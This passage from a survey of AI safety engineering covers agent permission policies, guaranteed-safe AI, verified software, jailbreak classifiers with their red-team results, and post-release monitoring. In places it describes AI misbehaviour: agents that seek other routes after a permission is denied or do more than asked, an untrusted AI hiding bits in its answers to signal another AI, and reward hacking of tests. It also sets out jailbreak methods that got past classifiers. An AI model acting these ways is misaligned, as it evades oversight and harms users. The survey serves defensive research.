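CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must write and update security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with such rules. Tallam and Miller expect policies to be duplicated and inconsistent in a company with hundreds of tools. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that permissions set in advance may not suit a later situation.

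When no rule settles the matter, the system asks the user, and users get tired of answering. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with people's files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

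Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Coding agents are already designed to ask for approval less often. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in Claude Code partly to reduce the fatigue of repeated prompts, and GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve an action once or for a whole session.

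Tracking how data moves through the system could be a safer way to ask users fewer questions, because the system can tell which actions depend on untrusted input. Tallam and Miller propose allowing low-risk actions, such as reading a calendar, after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files, and keeping the full checks for emails and payments. Someone still has to decide which actions belong in each group.

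### Harm through permitted actions

A policy that checks one action at a time can miss harm that results from several. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for purchases over $10,000, and an agent places three orders of $4,000 each. Each order is allowed, but together they exceed the limit. A rule about total spending would catch this, but someone would have to think of it in advance. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that asking the user to approve the action may not help either, because what appears on the screen may not include the information needed to judge it.

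This can happen without an attacker. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. Agents also look for another route when a user denies them permission, much as Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's simulated office tasks.

An AI system can cause harm without using any tools. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL does not check what the agent finally tells the user, so a false statement in a document can end up in a summary and lead the user to a bad decision. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks. If a user asks for dangerous information, the model's response depends on its training and any filters around it.

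## Proving a whole system safe against a specification

The policies in CaMeL and similar designs control an agent's actions, such as where it may send an email. Whether an action does harm depends on what happens afterwards, outside the software. Some researchers want to extend the proof to these effects. They would describe the system's surroundings mathematically, state which effects are acceptable, and prove that the AI cannot cause any others, or is at least very unlikely to.

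*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this family of approaches and argues that testing cannot replace it. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about three times per million miles. But this holds only if later journeys resemble the test journeys, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The paper compares today's AI with early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better civil engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

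### The three parts

A guaranteed safe system has three parts in addition to the AI:

- The world model predicts what would happen as a result of the AI's output.
- The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the AI against both. It returns a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

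Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that limit, as long as the estimate becomes reliable with enough computation.

The verifiers that check single networks, such as those for collision avoidance, have a specification but no world model.

The definition doesn't restrict how developers build the AI. It can be a network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier checks each output before it takes effect.

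### A water tank as an example

Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank overflows if the water level rises above 10 metres, and air gets into the pipes if it falls below 2 metres. Once a minute, the network reads a level sensor and sets how much water to add, from none to enough to raise the level by 0.5 metres.

The world model is a short equation:

new level = old level + u − d

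Here u is the water the pump adds and d is the water the town uses, both in metres of tank level. Nobody can predict d exactly, so the model allows any value between 0.1 and 0.3 metres per minute. It also allows a sensor error of up to 0.1 metres.

The specification is that the level must always stay between 2 and 10 metres.

The verifier considers the worst cases. If the sensor reads m, the true level is between m − 0.1 and m + 0.1. The tank cannot overflow in the next minute if

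(m + 0.1) + u − 0.1 ≤ 10

and it cannot fall too low if

(m − 0.1) + u − 0.3 ≥ 2

Together, these conditions allow any u between 2.4 − m and 10 − m. If the sensor reads 9.8 and the network outputs u = 0.4, the verifier blocks the command because the level could reach 10.2 metres. It would allow any u up to 0.2.

The system also needs a replacement for a blocked command. A simple rule is to switch the pump off if the sensor reads 6 metres or more, and otherwise to run it at full power. With the pump off, the level falls by at least 0.1 metres. At full power, the pump adds more than the town can use. So if the level starts between 2 and 10 metres, it will still be within those limits a minute later. The same argument applies to every minute after that, so the tank stays safe as long as the world model is correct.

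This is essentially the Simplex design with its assumptions written down. One assumption is that the town uses at least 0.1 metres per minute. If someone closes the main valve, d falls to zero. An approved command of 0.2 at a reading of 9.8 could then raise the level to 10.1 metres, and the tank would overflow even though the mathematics is correct.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the world model and ways of building the specification by how much safety each would give if it worked. The table shows the two scales side by side, but a system can be at different levels on each.

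| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges rely on their intuition |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties |
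| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Rules that an AI assembles from parts that people have audited |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

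The tank's specification is at level 3. A rule that the network must never command more than 0.5 metres would be at level 5 on the world-model scale, because it concerns only the command and holds whatever happens to the water.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, to reach level 4 or 5. They doubt that anyone could write an accurate enough model of human users or the world economy by hand, so AI would have to help build it. A system can combine levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

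The guarantee can take account of doubts about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong in any one step, a system proved safe for n steps will meet its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute. The tank then has at least a 99.86% chance of staying within its limits for a day, but the lower bound falls to 59% for a year, which has 525,600 minutes. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an overflow.

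Supporters suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This helps if engineers use that time to inspect the sensors and correct the model, but repeating the same proof with the same assumptions would not make the tank safer.

### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. Proofs need complete rules, and he pointed out that physics, chemistry and biology lack them. Predictions also need starting conditions, which nobody can measure completely for something like a human body. He criticised a proposal for a machine that makes DNA only after proving the sequence is harmless. In his view, predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole body at the level of molecules.

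Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the widely used program-testing tool Hypothesis, accepts in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verification is useful but thinks its supporters claim too much. His main objection is that the three-part design leaves the problem unsolved, because a developer with a proof still has to convince others that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather developers spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

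He also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for a verifier to check. That is true of current verifiers but matters less for a design like the tank's, where the verifier checks commands instead of weights.

### The replies

The supporters' main technical reply is that a world model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes things that never will. The tank's model does not predict how much water the town will use or need data on who is taking a shower. For any system where engineers can find reliable limits, this answers Dickson's point about starting conditions.

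Wide limits can make a proof impossible, though. Suppose the engineers want to allow for a burst pipe and raise the maximum use to 1 metre per minute. The pump can add only 0.5, so no controller can guarantee that the level stays above 2 metres. The verifier would correctly reject every design, and the town would have to buy a bigger pump or accept a weaker guarantee.

One of the paper's co-authors has applied the same idea to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating the rest of the body. The co-author accepts that this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies and is too hard for current technology.

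A second reply is that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. No method can prove interesting properties of every possible program, but engineers don't need one if they write their programs with a proof in mind. Chip designers already follow rules that keep circuits simple enough to check. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so on this view an AI would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, and a small, trusted program would check it before allowing the action.

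For the DNA machine, another co-author suggested a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The machine would need to prove only that a requested sequence is on the list. Engineers could probably build this, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers couldn't make anything new until the board had examined it.

An untrusted AI can hide information in an answer even when the answer is proven to meet the specification. If 256 answers all meet it, the AI's choice among them can carry eight bits, perhaps to another AI. Supporters would therefore like to prove that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, but limiting the number of acceptable answers would also reduce the risk.

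Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing a world model at least records them where others can check them. This is a good reason to write a model, but it doesn't make the model accurate. Hatfield-Dodds also wants developers to state their assumptions, but doubts that a formal proof adds much once they have.

The other argument is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work, and that this requires a world predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for all of them. An AI might also predict people well even if no one can turn its knowledge into a model that humans can audit.

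### Which objections remain

Dickson's objection is too broad if it covers every physical system, since the tank has a useful guarantee and engineers already verify some aircraft controllers. It remains strong for systems whose surroundings include people or living cells. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, without saying which are likely, and having the verifier check every one. That could work for an operator who may or may not close a valve, but it is hard to see how it would work for a chatbot, whose users could do almost anything with its answers.

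Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person receiving it. A developer could instead require a chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. A co-author has since said that the approach is not promising for chatbots and is better suited to power grids and supply chains.

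This concession weakens the claim that advanced AI in general needs such guarantees. Critics complain that supporters cite narrow, well-understood systems to show that the method is feasible, and powerful general-purpose AI to show that it is necessary. Supporters answer that many narrow guarantees could still protect the infrastructure that a dangerous AI would attack.

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection also remains, because no proof can show that the world model it relies on is correct. Supporters would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and switches to a backup when they differ. For the tank, it could raise an alarm as soon as the level stopped falling with the pump off. Watching for a broken assumption is sensible because the guarantee was always conditional on the model, although critics have replied that a system with a real guarantee would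 not need a monitor. The monitor works only if there is time to act after the first sign of trouble.

### ARIA changes its programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was the most direct attempt to turn these ideas into working tools. One part, TA1, develops the languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. Another, TA2, was meant to develop specialised AI systems that could use them.

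By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the second phase of TA2, shortly before applications were due to close. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. He thought they would soon gain many of the required abilities anyway, so a dedicated machine-learning team had become much less valuable. He had also come to think that ARIA would more likely than not fail to find a suitable team.

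ARIA expanded TA1 instead. The tools were originally meant for controllers of physical systems, and the plan now also covers software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents that people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall. It would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires.

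ARIA plans to release the tools as open source, partly so that AI companies can train models with them. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may find a way to pass without solving the problem. A proof checker is harder to cheat because the code has to be correct in every case.

Dalrymple says that he still believes in the original vision, and that work on information technology will have an effect sooner. The new direction also avoids much of the critics' case, because a firewall handles digital messages, which engineers can describe far more completely than they can describe a town or a patient. A successful demonstration would be good evidence for verified software, but it wouldn't show that anyone can model the less orderly parts of the world.

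### AI systems that write proofs

ARIA was right to expect rapid progress in writing proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it largely by itself in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a community project to do the same, which they expected to take years.

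Two months later, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof within about a day. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a wrong proof.

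AI now seems able to write proofs soon enough to help with verification, which critics had doubted. But the two groups also had to certify that the proof's opening statement was the Riemann Hypothesis. They could do this because mathematicians have long agreed on that statement. There is no agreed statement of what it means for a hospital assistant to be safe, and a longer proof would not provide one.

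### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported on a project with Theorem, a verification company. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for testing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

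OSS-Fuzz relies on fuzzing, which runs code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An input of just 16 bytes has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 10²⁵ years.

RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* describes how Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into specifications. Each specification requires that no input meeting the stated conditions can cause a failure, whereas a fuzz test looks for failures by trying many inputs. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 in a typical proof. People could not realistically read them all, so a separate program called Rocq checked each proof against its specification.

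The project also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which tests had missed for years. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Another was in libexpat, a popular program for reading XML files. Claude fixed bugs it had found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

The proofs apply to compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so a mistake by the compiler cannot slip in between the proof and the program. But they rest on specific assumptions about the machine:

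- The processor uses the RISC-V instruction set. Most laptops and servers use others, and the same library compiled for one of them would need its own proof.
- The program runs in a single thread. Many real programs run several at once, which can interfere with each other's data.
- The program is statically linked, which means that it contains all the library code it needs and loads none while running.
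- Linux behaves as the project's model of it does.

These assumptions are the world model, the converted fuzz tests are the specification, and Rocq is the verifier. The three-part approach works well here because people designed the processor and the operating system and documented how they should behave. The main remaining risk is that a real machine differs from the model.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the libraries are now free of bugs, since each proof covers only the properties and inputs in its specification. For example, a theorem about another verified program, which compresses files, guarantees that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. That guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't cover decompressing a damaged file.

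Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of existing proofs to make verification of critical software considerably cheaper.

### Verified software around an unverified model

An AI agent uses ordinary software to open files and connect to websites, and ordinary software also confines it to its test environment. Attackers can exploit bugs in this software, and an agent may be able to use them to escape. Proving that such bugs are absent makes the whole system safer, including the interpreters and monitors that designs like CaMeL depend on.

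None of this restricts what the model does. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an XML file. A verified program can read the file without crashing and pass its full text, including the instruction, to the model. If the model follows the instruction and issues a payment request, verified payment software will send the exact amount requested to someone the user didn't intend to pay. Every component still meets its specification, because none of the specifications cover what the user wanted.

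An agent can also do harm through software that nobody has verified. A developer may be able to prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server would require a model of that server and of every other machine the program might contact.

Verifying the software that runs the model would not solve this either. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (November 2026) described a system that proves which language model produced a particular reply. An outside evaluator could use it to confirm that the model a company offers to customers is the one the evaluator tested. But the proof would be equally valid if the reply contained instructions for making a weapon.

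FlashProve also shows how much computation such proofs take. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, the proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. For each processor used, proving added about 72 times the computation of running the model normally. Anthropic warns that the published paper, the formally proved protocol and the code that runs may not match exactly, so people still have to compare them by hand.

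In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the idea of using AI to write verified software but said it could not replace work on the safety of AI itself. He expected machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written programs at the tasks it does best, so companies would keep using models that nobody can verify. He also doubted that restricting AI to answering questions would help for long, because a short loop that carries out each answer can turn such a tool into an agent.

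## Monitoring and updating models after release

If companies keep using models that nobody can verify, some failures will come to light only in use. The standard pipeline already ends with patches for such failures. Supporters of continuous updating want developers to plan for them from the start and treat release as the beginning of a loop:

1. Monitor the system for failures.
2. Reproduce each failure and look for similar ones.
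3. Update the model or the guardrails around it.
4. Test the new version, including on inputs that the old one handled well, and release it.

Developers who rely on monitoring and updating models after release accept that some attacks will succeed. The approach works only if they can detect an attack and update the model before attackers do much harm, and if each update stops more than the one attack that led to it.

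### One cycle for a language model

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They protected three chat models with a guard, which is a separate language model that screens prompts, and then attacked them with six automated methods. One method wrote harmful requests in a cipher, and another gradually led the conversation towards a forbidden subject.

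The team gave the defender one successful jailbreak from each method. Another language model summarised the trick in each one and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per method. The team trained the guard on these attempts and on harmless prompts, then set its threshold so that the refusal rate stayed about the same.

The retrained guard cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. For the cipher method, the guard had to recognise Morse code after training on other codes. A cheaper defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, worked well on repeats of an attack but much less well on altered versions.

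Refusals of ordinary requests hardly rose. However, these requests came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so Peng and colleagues warn that the result may partly reflect a good fit to that collection.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

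Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic doesn't report how much more often. An older model answers those requests instead. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, so the jailbreak gave attackers little additional capability.

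### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have been through several rounds of attack and redesign. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations for each category, and other programs translate, rephrase and disguise them.

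The team trains two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through. The developer covers a new danger by editing the list and generating new training data.

About 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. No submission got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The test also exposed a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

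A more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and used 23.7% more computation. The thousands of hours of human effort went into attacking the impractical prototype, not this version. Anthropic reports in *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* that a bug bounty did produce one universal jailbreak.

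More testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request across pieces of computer code and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its answer with code words. The separate classifiers missed these attacks because each saw only half of the exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt.

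That classifier needed more computation, so the team put a first check in front of it that uses less computation to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the main model computes anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

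| Version | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computation, relative to first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

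The final version saves a very large amount of computation. Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% as much as running the main model. The other gains are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the comparison in the table shows a drop of about a third, and the two middle versions refused fewer requests than the final one. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could be partly luck.

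Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though testers in the programme had found none. The experts needed great effort and automated tools. A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Two jailbreaks that relied on disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%.

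### Vassilev's theorem

Updating may be necessary because no fixed defence can be enough. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues this mathematically in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails. NIST presented the result as proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, and as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

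The proof concerns a policy Π, the set Γ of prompts that Π blocks, and a checker that accepts or rejects proofs of statements about those prompts. Vassilev shows that some true statement has no proof that the checker will accept. The statement is

"every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

where x is a blocked prompt. A prompt that repeats one word a million times has a very short program. A million random characters do not, because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

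The argument follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin:

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true of some of them.
2. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
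3. This program is short. It has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed part that does not grow with n. If n is a million, the number takes about 20 bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000, the program is about a hundred times shorter than n.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, and the statement would be false. A checker that accepts only true statements can therefore never accept a proof of it.

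This reasoning is sound, but its conclusion is about how far a prompt can be compressed. Vassilev also concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The proof doesn't show this, because every x in the argument belongs to Γ and is therefore already blocked by the policy.

The theorem can apply to a guardrail even if the guardrail stops every harmful prompt. For example, a guardrail that blocks all prompts is a finite rule, so there are true statements about program length that its checker cannot prove. An assistant that accepts only 50 approved questions is a less extreme example.

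Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each one, although nobody could build it. The proof also covers a case in which short programs output all the blocked prompts. The statement is then false for every blocked prompt, so a checker's failure to prove it is not a limitation.

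Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses similar mathematics to make a more careful claim. Any fixed verifier that never certifies a violation has a level of complexity above which it cannot certify behaviour, even when that behaviour complies with the policy. A guardrail that allows only certified behaviour would therefore refuse some harmless requests but wouldn't let harmful ones through.

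The theorem still supports the familiar trade-off between stopping harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but it gives no estimate of how many harmless requests a developer would have to refuse. It is still unknown whether a useful chatbot can have a guardrail that stops every harmful prompt. The evidence against this comes from experiments, such as the adaptive attacks that broke most published defences.

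The strong reading would not support updating guardrails, because an updated guardrail is still a finite set of rules and some prompt would defeat it too. Vassilev has a different reason for recommending constant red-teaming, frequent updates and preparations to limit the damage. He wants finding a new exploit to cost more than attackers can spend, which is a reasonable aim regardless of the argument from Gödel. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated the strong reading, and there seems to be no published rebuttal.

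### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) presents a cryptographic result about filters that see only the prompt and run much faster than the models they protect. Developers want such filters because slower ones would add too much delay and computation.

The result relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that nobody can read without a set amount of computing time. Roughly, the main model has time to uncover a hidden request, but the faster filter does not. Ball and colleagues prove that if such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

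Unlike Vassilev's theorem, Ball and colleagues' theorem is about harmful prompts getting past a filter. Blocking every prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because the filter would refuse innocent prompts too. But the theorem proves only that a model with this problem exists, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts also seemed contrived until 2016, when attackers used it to steal over $60 million.

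The attacks that scattered a request through computer code exploited a similar difference in ability without cryptography. Unlike the filter in the theorem, Anthropic's later classifiers also read the answer and the model's activations. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying only on a prompt filter that uses little compute, even if the developer keeps updating it.

### Detecting drift

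With ordinary distribution shift, developers may not know that the model is failing. A drift detector compares recent inputs with a reference batch from a period when the model worked well. For each feature, such as a customer's age, it uses a statistical test to estimate how likely a difference as large as the observed one would be if both batches came from the same distribution. If this probability is very low, the detector raises an alarm.

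A drift alarm shows that a model's inputs have changed. To find out whether accuracy has fallen, the developer needs correct answers for recent cases, which often arrive late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a bank may not learn of a loan default until months after approving the loan. Engineers therefore monitor input drift instead, although it is only weakly related to loss of accuracy.

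Leest and colleagues use the example of a music service that wants to predict which subscribers will leave. Suppose its model predicts that inactive subscribers will leave and active ones will stay, and that it is right about 70% of the first group and 95% of the second. If each group keeps behaving in the same way, these changes would affect accuracy as follows:

| Change | Recorded as active | Accuracy |
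|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90.0% |
| People listen more | 95% | 93.8% |
| People listen less | 50% | 82.5% |
| A data fault records some active subscribers as inactive | 50% | 63.0% |

A detector could raise an alarm in all of the last three cases, even though accuracy has risen in one of them. The detector cannot distinguish between the last two, but the service should consider retraining the model in one case and repair its data in the other.

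Developers can estimate current accuracy without new labels, but only by assuming a cause. One method, importance weighting, gives each old labelled example a weight of

(share of such inputs now) / (share of such inputs before)

If the share of active subscribers falls from 80% to 50%, each old example of an active subscriber gets a weight of 0.625 and each inactive one a weight of 2.5. The weighted examples give an estimated accuracy of 82.5%. This is correct if people really listen less, but if the drop comes from the data fault, the true accuracy is 63%.

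Leest and colleagues tested importance weighting on real data with simulated changes, measuring accuracy with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. When subscribers became less active, the method's estimate of the score was off by only 0.01 on average. When a fault erased the activity data of half the subscribers, the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

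The proposed method uses records of faults in the data system. It reproduces these faults in old labelled data, adjusts for population changes using only unaffected features, and then runs the model on the result. In tests with simulated faults, treating faults and population changes separately generally gave better estimates. The main tests assume that engineers have already identified each fault, so an unrecorded fault could still mislead them.

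### Models that adapt during use

Test-time adaptation makes updating much faster by letting the model adjust itself to unlabelled inputs as they arrive. A simple form adjusts the normalisation layers in many image networks. These layers subtract a feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. If a new hospital scanner raises a feature's average from 10 to 14, the network can start subtracting 14, so that later layers again receive values in the range they were trained on.

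Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, goes further and adjusts a small set of weights to make the model's predictions more confident. It does this by minimising their entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

The sum is over all classes, and p is the probability of each class. A prediction of 60% for one class and 40% for another has an entropy of about 0.67. At 90% and 10%, it falls to about 0.33.

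Confidence is a useful signal for updating the model if its predictions are mostly right and the shift has only lowered its confidence. If they are mostly wrong, the same update makes the model more confident in its errors. With the music service's data fault, adaptation would make the model more certain that active subscribers were about to leave. An attacker who can supply some of the inputs may also be able to steer the updates. And because the weights change during use, nobody has tested the exact model that makes a given prediction.

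### What updates can break and what they come too late for

An update can break things that worked. If a new version corrects a model's output on 5% of inputs and breaks it on 3%, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but a user who depended on the 3% sees only the new failures. Developers can catch some of these failures by repeating old tests. Nancy Wang of the security company 1Password told Help Net Security that every change to a model, prompt or agent should automatically trigger a test against a set of known attacks.

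A company cannot repeat extensive human testing for every weekly patch. The last version of Anthropic's classifiers, for example, went through about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Formal proofs also have to be redone, because each one covers only one exact set of weights. If the developer retrains the network, it has to verify the network again from scratch and revise any safety case that relied on the old results. If it updates only a separate guardrail, proofs about the main model still hold, but earlier tests of the two together do not.

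The loop also cannot prevent harm from answers given before a fix. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer recognises a harmful answer only after the user has received it. If a jailbreak works 200 times a day and takes three days to find and fix, users will have received 600 harmful answers. That may be tolerable for insults or spam, but if one answer is enough to help someone build a weapon, a later update cannot undo the harm. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response suits some threats better than others.

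Finally, a developer can update only the copies it controls. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers used it through online services. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, and anyone with an old copy can keep using it. A public description of a fix may also show attackers what to try on the old version.

### Approving updates in advance

Regulators usually approve a fixed product, which fits badly with constant updating. If every significant change to a medical device needs a new review, its manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

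- A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, testing and release, and states the results that a new version must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of those changes and of how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. Other significant changes still need a review, and the device generally has to keep its intended use.

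For a diabetic eye disease classifier like the ones D'Amour and colleagues tested, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model for a new camera. The new version would have to detect at least 90% of cases on that camera and do no worse than before on the other cameras.

The protocol also has to limit how many times the manufacturer can test new versions. If a version that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that tested 20 such versions on separate samples of patients would have a 64% chance that at least one would pass. If it reused the same patients each time, it could also end up tuning the model to the test.

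These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as a new camera or an older group of patients. A similar plan for a chatbot could not list jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet, but it could specify how to retrain a guardrail, which attacks to repeat, and how many more harmless requests the new version may refuse. Setting a pass mark for the chatbot as a whole would be harder, because people use it for so many things.

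## Validating AI as safety-critical engineering does

The FDA's plans depend on tests that each new version must pass. But passing a test supports only a modest claim, and engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants need to make much stronger ones. They collect evidence at every stage of development and explain in writing why it shows that the system is safe enough.

### How much a passed test proves

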